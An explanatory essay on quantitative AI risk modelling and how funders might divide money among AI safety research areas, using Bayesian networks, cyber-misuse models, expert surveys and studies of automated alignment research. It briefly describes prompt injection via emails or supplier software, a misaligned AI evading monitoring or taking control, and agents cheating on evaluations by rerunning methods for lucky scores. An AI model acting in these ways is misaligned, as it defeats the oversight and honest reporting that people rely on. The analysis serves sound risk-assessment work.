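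Representing dependence requires more probabilities. Four yes-or-no variables need 4 probabilities if they are independent. If each may depend on all the earlier ones, they need up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, because the fourth variable needs a separate probability for each of the eight combinations of the first three. A network in which each variable depends only on the one before needs 7. With ten variables, the three figures are 10, 1,023 and 19. A network needs fewer probabilities when it leaves out arrows between variables, and each missing arrow is an assumption that the modeller should be able to defend.

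### Letting the attacker respond

The network above shows what would happen if attackers disguised more commands, but not whether they would. A two-level model can address this by letting the attacker choose after the defender. The attacker's choice then depends on the defences, unlike in the earlier example of the two port cities.

Suppose attackers can plant instructions for the company's agent in an email or in a supplier's software. In the past, 80% of attacks came by email. If the route is unguarded, an attack costs $100,000 by email and $60,000 through the supplier. Guarding only one route cuts losses on that route by 90%, while splitting the effort between them cuts losses on each by 60%.

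| Defence | Loss from an email attack | Loss from a supplier attack | Average if attackers keep their habits | Loss if attackers choose the worse route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard email | $10,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Guard the supplier route | $100,000 | $6,000 | $81,200 | $100,000 |
| Divide the effort | $40,000 | $24,000 | $36,800 | $40,000 |

The company should guard email if attackers keep their habits, but divide the effort if they study the defences and want to do as much damage as possible. If there are attackers of both kinds, dividing the effort is better when more than about 46% of them adapt. The company no longer needs a probability for each route, but it needs to know what attackers want and how much they can find out.

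The National Academies committee recommended this type of model for protecting infrastructure. Some of these models have a third stage, in which the defender responds to the attack, for example by sending electricity around a damaged line. Students at the US Naval Postgraduate School had used such methods in more than 100 studies of networks, including power grids, railways and water supplies.

### Early models of AI risk

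AI companies have mostly measured what their systems can do, rather than the harm that might follow. Touzet and colleagues argue that ability test scores should be inputs to a risk model, and that analysts should map the route from ability to harm before estimating its probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues found a similar problem in companies' rules about when a model becomes too dangerous (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). Most set a yes-or-no limit, often with vague words such as "meaningful", and gave no probabilities.

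Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a method based on the one that engineers use for nuclear power stations. Assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their reasoning in a workbook. The workbook then combines the estimates in a report card. For the likelihood of a harmful scenario, they suggest:

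P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

This is one path through an event tree. Assessors have little history of AI to learn from, so they choose broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. The bands avoid false precision but can leave a very wide range. For instance, if each of the three probabilities is between 1% and 10%, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

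Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's parts, but that nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates. A capable system may also fail in ways that no one has put in the tree.

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, partly because these can combine expert opinion with test results. An analyst can treat an opinion as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of AI-written scam emails will succeed, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 10 emails. If 10 out of 20 real test emails then succeed, the new estimate is (3 + 10) / (10 + 20), or about 43%. With a weight of 100 emails, the estimate would be about 33%, so the choice of weight can matter as much as the expert's answer.

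Their paper illustrates the approach with AI-assisted phishing but does not present a finished network with tested results. It contrasts Bayesian networks with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values to see how uncertain the answer is. They say Monte Carlo simulation usually needs historical data, but analysts can also draw values from experts' estimates. The next example combines Monte Carlo simulation with a Bayesian network.

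### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

A more complete attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model is a Bayesian network built around a product:

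Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Some risk models divide the chance that an attack succeeds into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, and estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This is enough if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. Real attackers may repeat steps or take them in a different order, so the experts making the estimates have to account for this in their own judgment.

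The network also links each factor to an AI system's score on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. A more capable AI system can therefore raise several factors at once, which is one important source of correlation between them. Neither test measures how well an AI system can deceive people, though some of the attacks depend on deception.

The models still assume independence in some places. When either of two techniques would be enough, they treat the success of each as independent of the other. If each works half the time, the models give the attacker a 75% chance of success, but the true chance is only 50% if both fail against the same targets. The models also leave out how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but the omission means the models represent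 correlation better than feedback.

The team estimated the risk without AI from crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, and one expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, then discussed their differences and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

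The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation in which each draw took all its values from the same expert. Someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Estimated losses were higher still for a hypothetical system that could complete every task in the two tests. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

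Estimated losses fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the models calculate an average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. With values of 1, 2 and 30, the average is 6.5. Lowering the highest value to 3 reduces the average to 2 without changing the best guess. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which could make AI seem to reduce the risk.

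On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities in a product are each 70% too low, the product is 0.3³, or about 3%, of its correct value. In some cases, the human experts predicted an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

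The human estimates also became more uncertain for more capable AI, and the estimated chance of extreme losses grew. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks instead. These comparisons can also mislead, because the narrow ranges distorted some scenarios more than others.

### The case for a simpler equation

The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to consider up to 50 cases. For each case, the expert gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence, for a total of up to 200 numbers per round. The team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time to reduce the work, but the process still took weeks or months. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that early AI risk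 models have to rely heavily on experts because many of the risks have no precedent.

More detail can also hide how little anyone knows. The National Academies committee complained that "undue complexity" had made some of the US government's risk models hard to understand or test. One bioterrorism model needed far more expert estimates than its few experts could justify, and only the contractor that built it could run it. The health department received the results without the software, so it could not test different assumptions, and it declined to rely on the results.

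Another method scored the security of a group of buildings. In an example for Chicago, improvements raised the score from 52.48 to 68.78, which the method's developers described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee observed that if each score could be off by 20%, the true scores might be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would reverse the result.

A product of three or four numbers is much easier to check than a model that represents dependence. A critic can see which estimate is doubtful, replace it and recalculate the answer in a minute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical predictions are useful because people can compare them with what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, somebody should revise the model. That is a good argument for using numbers, but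 it applies to the simple equation too.

Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts must keep reviewing a Bayesian network's arrows as well as its probabilities, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in the reports that supply the data. They suggest testing a network on past incidents, such as a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. The network passes if it gives such a campaign a high probability using only what people knew beforehand. One success would not prove much, but repeated failures would be a good reason to abandon the network.

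Still, leaving out dependence is also a guess, because it assumes there is none. A complicated model can be useful even if its final score is unreliable. At the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a simulation showed that a bomb could do more damage than the engineers had expected. The authority then used one of the models the committee had criticised to compare ways of protecting the site, and chose an option it could afford.

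### When more detail changes the decision

An analyst can start with the simple product and ask how much dependence it would take to reverse the choice. Suppose the company with the AI agent can afford either to keep its filter and add the reviewer, or to buy a better filter that misses only 2% of harmful commands. If the old filter and the reviewer are independent, together they miss 1%, so the reviewer is the better choice. If a share b of their failures has a common cause, they miss:

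0.1b + (0.1 × (1 − b))²

This reaches 2% when b is about 12%, so the company only needs to know whether b is above or below that value. If tests suggest that 20% to 50% of the failures are shared, it should buy the better filter. If the plausible range is 5% to 30%, the choice is uncertain, and testing both safeguards on the same commands could be worth the cost.

If the new filter would miss 15% of harmful commands, the company can keep the old filter without building a more detailed model of dependence, because the old filter and the reviewer would miss only 10% even if they always failed together.

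## What this means for AI safety research priorities

The company choosing between a reviewer and a better filter could test both. Funders of AI safety research know much less about what their money will achieve, and they have to divide it among whole fields. Hendrycks and Mazeika match these fields to factors in the risk equation: alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness research reduces vulnerability. If risk really were a product of these factors, funders could divide their money by a simple rule.

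### The rule for a pure product

Suppose the three factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. Halving any one of them halves the risk to 0.045. Reducing the 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the risk by 11%, while reducing the 0.2 to 0.1 cuts it by 50%. Money should therefore go to the factor where a given proportional cut costs least, even if that factor isn't the largest.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this rule to threats such as asteroids and engineered viruses. They write the probability of extinction as

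p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Because each factor is conditional on the ones before it, the product is exact. To decide where to spend, they ask which factor people can halve most often.

A factor close to 100% may be a poor target, because it can be very hard to bring down to 50%. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on reducing g, and would fund finding and deflecting asteroids (which reduces c) and securing the food supply (which reduces e).

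The rule applies only within a single product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Risks from separate hazards add up, so a funder choosing between hazards should compare absolute reductions. Halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 0.1% risk removes 0.05.

### Reasons to fund more than one area

Multiplying the factors in a risk equation does not by itself justify funding work on all of them. Suppose every $1 million spent on alignment halves the hazard, no matter how much people have already spent, and every $2 million spent on robustness halves vulnerability. A funder who spent $4 million on alignment would halve the hazard four times, leaving 1/16 of the risk. Splitting the money equally would halve the hazard twice and vulnerability once, leaving 1/8, so the funder should spend it all on alignment even though both factors are in the equation.

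Dividing the money makes sense if each area has diminishing returns. Suppose a funder has 10 units of effort. If x units go to alignment, (1 + x)⁻² of the hazard remains, and if y units go to robustness, (1 + y)⁻¹ of the vulnerability remains. Both factors start at 1, so a disaster is certain if nobody does any work. The remaining risk is:

(1 + x)⁻² × (1 + y)⁻¹

With x units of effort on alignment and y on robustness, slightly more alignment work cuts the risk by a proportion of 2 / (1 + x) per unit, and slightly more robustness work cuts it by 1 / (1 + y). If one rate were higher, the funder could reduce the risk further by moving effort to that area, so the two rates are equal at the best split. Setting them equal, with x + y = 10, gives 7 units for alignment and 3 for robustness.

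| Alignment | Robustness | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/121 (0.83%) |
| 7 | 3 | 1/256 (0.39%) |
| 5 | 5 | 1/216 (0.46%) |
| 0 | 10 | 1/11 (9.1%) |

The equal split is almost as good as the best one, and alignment alone leaves about twice as much risk as either.

A funder with a smaller budget of only one unit should instead spend it all on alignment, because alignment work is the more productive of the two until it has received a full unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise find that funding every layer of defence tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

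The relevant total includes other funders' spending. If they have already put 7 units into alignment and none into robustness, a new funder with 3 units should give all 3 to robustness.

Uncertainty is another reason to divide the money. Suppose two research areas each have a 50% chance of being on the right track. If an area is, each unit of effort halves its factor, with no diminishing returns. If it isn't, the effort achieves nothing. A funder with two units can expect these average risks:

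| How the two areas are related | Both units in one area | One unit in each |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is on the right track | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Each succeeds or fails independently | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Splitting the money helps in the first two cases but not in the third, where the second area does not protect against failure in the first.

### Risks that neither area reduces

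Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a disaster from a common cause that alignment and robustness work do nothing about. For example, a developer in a hurry might release a system without using the results of either. With the best split of the 10 units, the total risk is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 1/256 ≈ 1.39%

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39% |
| Halve the product of hazard and vulnerability | 1.19% |
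| Reduce that product to zero | 1.00% |
| Halve the common cause | 0.89% |

Halving the risk from the common cause would reduce total risk more than eliminating the risk from the product, but it may also take more effort. Halving the product would take about three more units of effort. If those units would cut the common cause by more than about a fifth, the funder should use them there instead.

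Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken many defences at once, such as bad global governance. In their aviation example, a terrorist attack closed one airport, and diverted planes crowded another so badly that aircraft had to taxi along the runway. Two of them collided there, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Keeping taxiing planes off the runway was a good safeguard, but it required room for them elsewhere.

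### Ranking projects or choosing a portfolio

Funders often rank projects by merit and work down the list until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this method can miss the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated.

For example, suppose a funder can afford two of these three projects, all of which aim to prevent the same disaster:

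| Project | Chance of success | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | If researchers can read a model's intentions from its internal activity |
| B | 55% | In most of the cases where A succeeds, and in no others |
| C | 50% | Independently of A and B |

A funder who follows a ranking picks A and B, which together have a 60% chance of preventing the disaster, because B never succeeds where A fails. A and C together have an 80% chance. A score for B alone can't show this, because B's value depends on which other projects are funded. Cox therefore recommends choosing the portfolio, or set of projects, that does best as a whole, and argues that the scoring systems used in homeland security, environmental management and business generally ignore correlations between projects.

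A funder who cares only about average savings can rank projects by benefit per dollar when they protect against separate losses, such as floods in different towns. The average savings add up whether or not the projects tend to succeed together. Correlation matters when projects guard against the same loss, as layers of AI safety work do, or when the funder especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

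A ranking of research areas can fill up with similar projects. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical AI research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concerned better tests for dangerous abilities. A funder who worked down the list could end up with several ways to detect that a model is dangerous but few ways to make it safer.

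The survey multiplies ratings, which has the problems described earlier, and many of its averages come from very few people. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, it would have fallen from first place to a tie for fourth. O'Brien and colleagues, who describe the results as directional, also recruited mainly researchers who had published in the areas listed and may have been inclined to rate their own field highly.

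The survey's more useful result may be the list of eight areas that experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million. Some involve security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and others involve a deep understanding of how models work. Returns in these areas might increase with funding, so that the first $10 million achieves little and the next $90 million a lot. A funder who divides $100 million equally among ten areas could give some of them too little to be useful.

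### What divides the main positions

Hendrycks argues for pursuing several kinds of AI safety research because no single layer of defence is foolproof. He thinks preventing an accident is usually cheaper than limiting its damage, but designers need to do both. The *Titanic*, for example, had watertight compartments but too few lifeboats, partly because its designers expected the boats to ferry passengers to another ship. He also warns that layers can interfere with each other. Someone who avoids other people to escape a virus, for instance, may weaken their immune system. His arguments support having more than one layer, but they don't determine how to divide research effort among the layers.

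Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend substantial funding for every layer in most cases, because of diminishing returns. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

They also identify a difficulty particularly relevant to AI. In one of their scenarios, an AI system kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Unlike an asteroid, such a system could anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them.

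On a more pessimistic view, a misaligned system far more capable than people might evade any monitoring, break through any defence and prevent any recovery. Exposure and vulnerability would then both be close to 1, however much people spent on reducing them, and the risk would roughly equal the hazard. People could reduce the risk only by giving the system safe goals or not building it. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that people might be unable to cope after losing control of such a system, but still recommend all four of their research areas.

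The pessimistic conclusion follows from the rule about proportional cuts, just as it makes sense to spend nothing on keeping a large asteroid's effects local. But few people can be certain of its premise. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a misaligned system would defeat every later defence, and a 10% chance that good defences could work. If v is the share of the risk that remains in the second case, then:

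Risk = hazard × (0.9 + 0.1v)

If a dangerous system has a 90% chance of defeating every defence, even the best possible defences would lower the risk by only 10%, while halving the hazard would lower it by 50%. If that chance is 50%, the best possible defences could halve the risk. Someone who leans towards thinking that defences would fail should therefore still fund later defences if they are cheap enough. Monitoring could also be valuable on this view if it catches a dangerous system before it can defeat every defence.

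Supporters of resilience want society to be ready for AI systems that fail or that people misuse. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba explains the approach of the OpenAI Foundation, a grant-making body. Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team believed benefiting society depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. Zaremba still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle", and compares AI with fire and electricity. Cities learned to live with fire through hydrants, fire departments and building codes, and with electricity through insulated wires and circuit breakers.

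That comparison works best for harms that people can survive and learn from. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives a reason resilience might also help with larger threats. A civilisation that handles pandemics and nuclear dangers well would have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when a worse threat arrived.

Preparation for one disaster does not always help with another. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places could withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large volcanic eruptions, and finds that none is resilient to all seven. Isolation and growing enough food locally often help, but some sources of resilience conflict with others. The seven threats do not include a misaligned AI system, and an island that keeps out a virus might not keep out an AI that is looking for survivors.

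The main disagreement is therefore about whether people could still limit the damage once a hazard has become real. Part of it comes from picturing different hazards. Suppose one danger is that somebody releases a virus designed with AI, and public health defences fail to contain it 20% of the time. Another is that an AI system seizes control and no defence works. Two funders might agree that the total risk is about 11% (ignoring the small chance of both disasters) but disagree about where it comes from:

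| | Risk from a virus | Risk from a takeover | Total if defences fail half as often | Total if a takeover is half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First funder | 50% × 20% = 10% | 1% | 6% | 10.5% |
| Second funder | 5% × 20% = 1% | 10% | 10.5% | 6% |

If both improvements cost the same, the first funder should prefer public health and the second should prefer alignment, even though they could agree completely about how to use the risk equation.

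### What experts consider most dangerous

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their estimates after seeing other people's answers and reasons. For each risk in their area of expertise, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this first assuming that companies and governments continue their existing practices, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risk.

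| Risk | With existing practices | With practical steps | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | About 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

The practical steps reduce the first and last risks by about the same number of percentage points. For risks that add up, these absolute reductions matter more than the proportional ones in the last column. A funder would also need to know what each reduction costs, which the study did not cover.

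Saeri and colleagues say that they did not measure how tractable the risks are. They left the practical steps vague on purpose, so experts may have imagined different policies. The larger falls in some estimates might mean that experts consider those risks easier to reduce, or only that those estimates were higher to begin with and had further to fall.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under existing practices. If these catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as about 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon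 could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

In other surveys, specialists tended to give higher probabilities for extreme events than skilled forecasters did, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join a study like this. The definition of catastrophe is also broad. Society could recover from many disasters that cost $100 billion, so a high estimate for this kind of catastrophe is consistent with a strong case for resilience.

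The study also describes a possible common cause. Experts considered AI developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the risks, but competition discourages developers from being cautious and encourages them to press for weaker regulation. Developers' caution and government regulation could therefore weaken together, leaving neither able to make up for the other's failures.

### Cheaper research on measurable failures

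Some alignment research has become much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines whether AI agents can improve a model's behaviour when existing tests already measure the problem. It covers ten failures, including deception, invented facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, a team of five agents had up to 48 hours to devise training methods for a small open model. A separate evaluator scored every method and disqualified any that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

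The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. On average, the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours.

That comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, which may partly have been lucky. But the difference in cost is large. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. A single researcher working the full eight hours on one idea at $150 an hour costs $1,200. (The first figure leaves out the computing used to train and test the models.)

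In a smaller study closer to real development, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

A funder shouldn't necessarily spend much more on research when it becomes more productive. Suppose agents make each unit of alignment work ten times as productive in the earlier example, so that (1 + 10x)⁻² of the hazard remains after x units. The best split of 10 units moves only from 7 for alignment and 3 for reducing vulnerability to 7.3 and 2.7, although the product of hazard and vulnerability falls from 1/256 to about 1/20,000.

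But if the 1% common-cause risk comes from failures that no test measures, the total risk falls only from 1.39% to about 1.00%. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from failures the agents cannot work on, so experienced researchers may do more good by working on those. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about new or rare failures, for which the agents have no score to improve. They propose training a model to forecast which failures will appear in the next generation, and turning a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

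Agents may also produce misleading results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, but in none of the methods they reported as best. The agents mostly cheated by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worry more about mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people find it hard to check an important part of alignment research, combining many results into an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, so ten of their studies might provide little more evidence than one.

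The difference can be very large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain kind of study, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. After five passes, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

- about 1 in 3,100 if the studies are independent, because 0.2⁵ / (1 + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.0003
- 1 in 6 if all five studies share the same blind spot, because 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.17

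Human researchers share blind spots too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Later experiments eventually expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often this would happen, but the possibility gives funders a reason to pay for independent checks that use different models, data and methods.

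### New money for resilience

Funders have started to put large sums into what they call resilience. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience programme. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion over the coming years on AI resilience and on curing diseases.

The programme covers more than its name usually implies. Its four initial areas are biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models, which includes alignment research. Even the work on biological threats covers several factors. Making dangerous materials harder to obtain reduces the hazard, cleaning indoor air reduces exposure, and developing medical treatments reduces vulnerability or helps people recover. The $130 million therefore can't be treated as spending on coping and recovery alone.

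In September 2026, OpenAI committed a further $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes this as subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The commitment's value depends partly on what OpenAI charges for those products, so it isn't directly comparable with $1 billion in grants. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the company had faced more scrutiny since its agent broke into Hugging Face in July.

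Zaremba's case for these priorities depends partly on what others already spend. AI companies invest heavily in making their own models safe, and large firms can pay for their own cybersecurity, so the foundation wants to help organisations with fewer resources. This is a good argument if returns diminish, because the first dollar spent on a small water company's security may do more than the next dollar spent on a bank's. Zaremba does not estimate how much spending in each area would reduce the risk, and a funder would need at least a rough estimate to compare the areas.

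### Questions for a funder

A funder who wants to use the risk equation to choose between AI safety projects could start with these questions:

- Which hazard would the project reduce, and how large is it? A stockpile of masks could save many lives in a pandemic but would do nothing about an AI system that resists being switched off.
- By what percentage would the next grant reduce a factor, given what other people will spend anyway? An area's past successes may show only that someone else has already done the cheapest work.
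- Is the grant large enough to achieve anything? If a project needs $50 million before it produces results, the funder should find partners or leave it to someone with more money.
- What would make this project fail at the same time as the others in the portfolio? If they all depend on the same AI model to check their results, the funder could pay for a check by a different model or by people.
- How would anyone know if the factor had not fallen? Better scores on a public test are weaker evidence than better behaviour in situations the researchers did not choose.
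- Would developers respond to the improvement by taking more risk, for instance by releasing a system more widely?
- Would the project still work after the hazard had struck? A recovery plan stored only on the network it is meant to restore could be useless when people need it.
- Would a better estimate change the decision? In the example with 10 units, an equal split leaves only about 19% more risk than the best one, so a funder who has already decided to support both areas may not need to know the exact curves.
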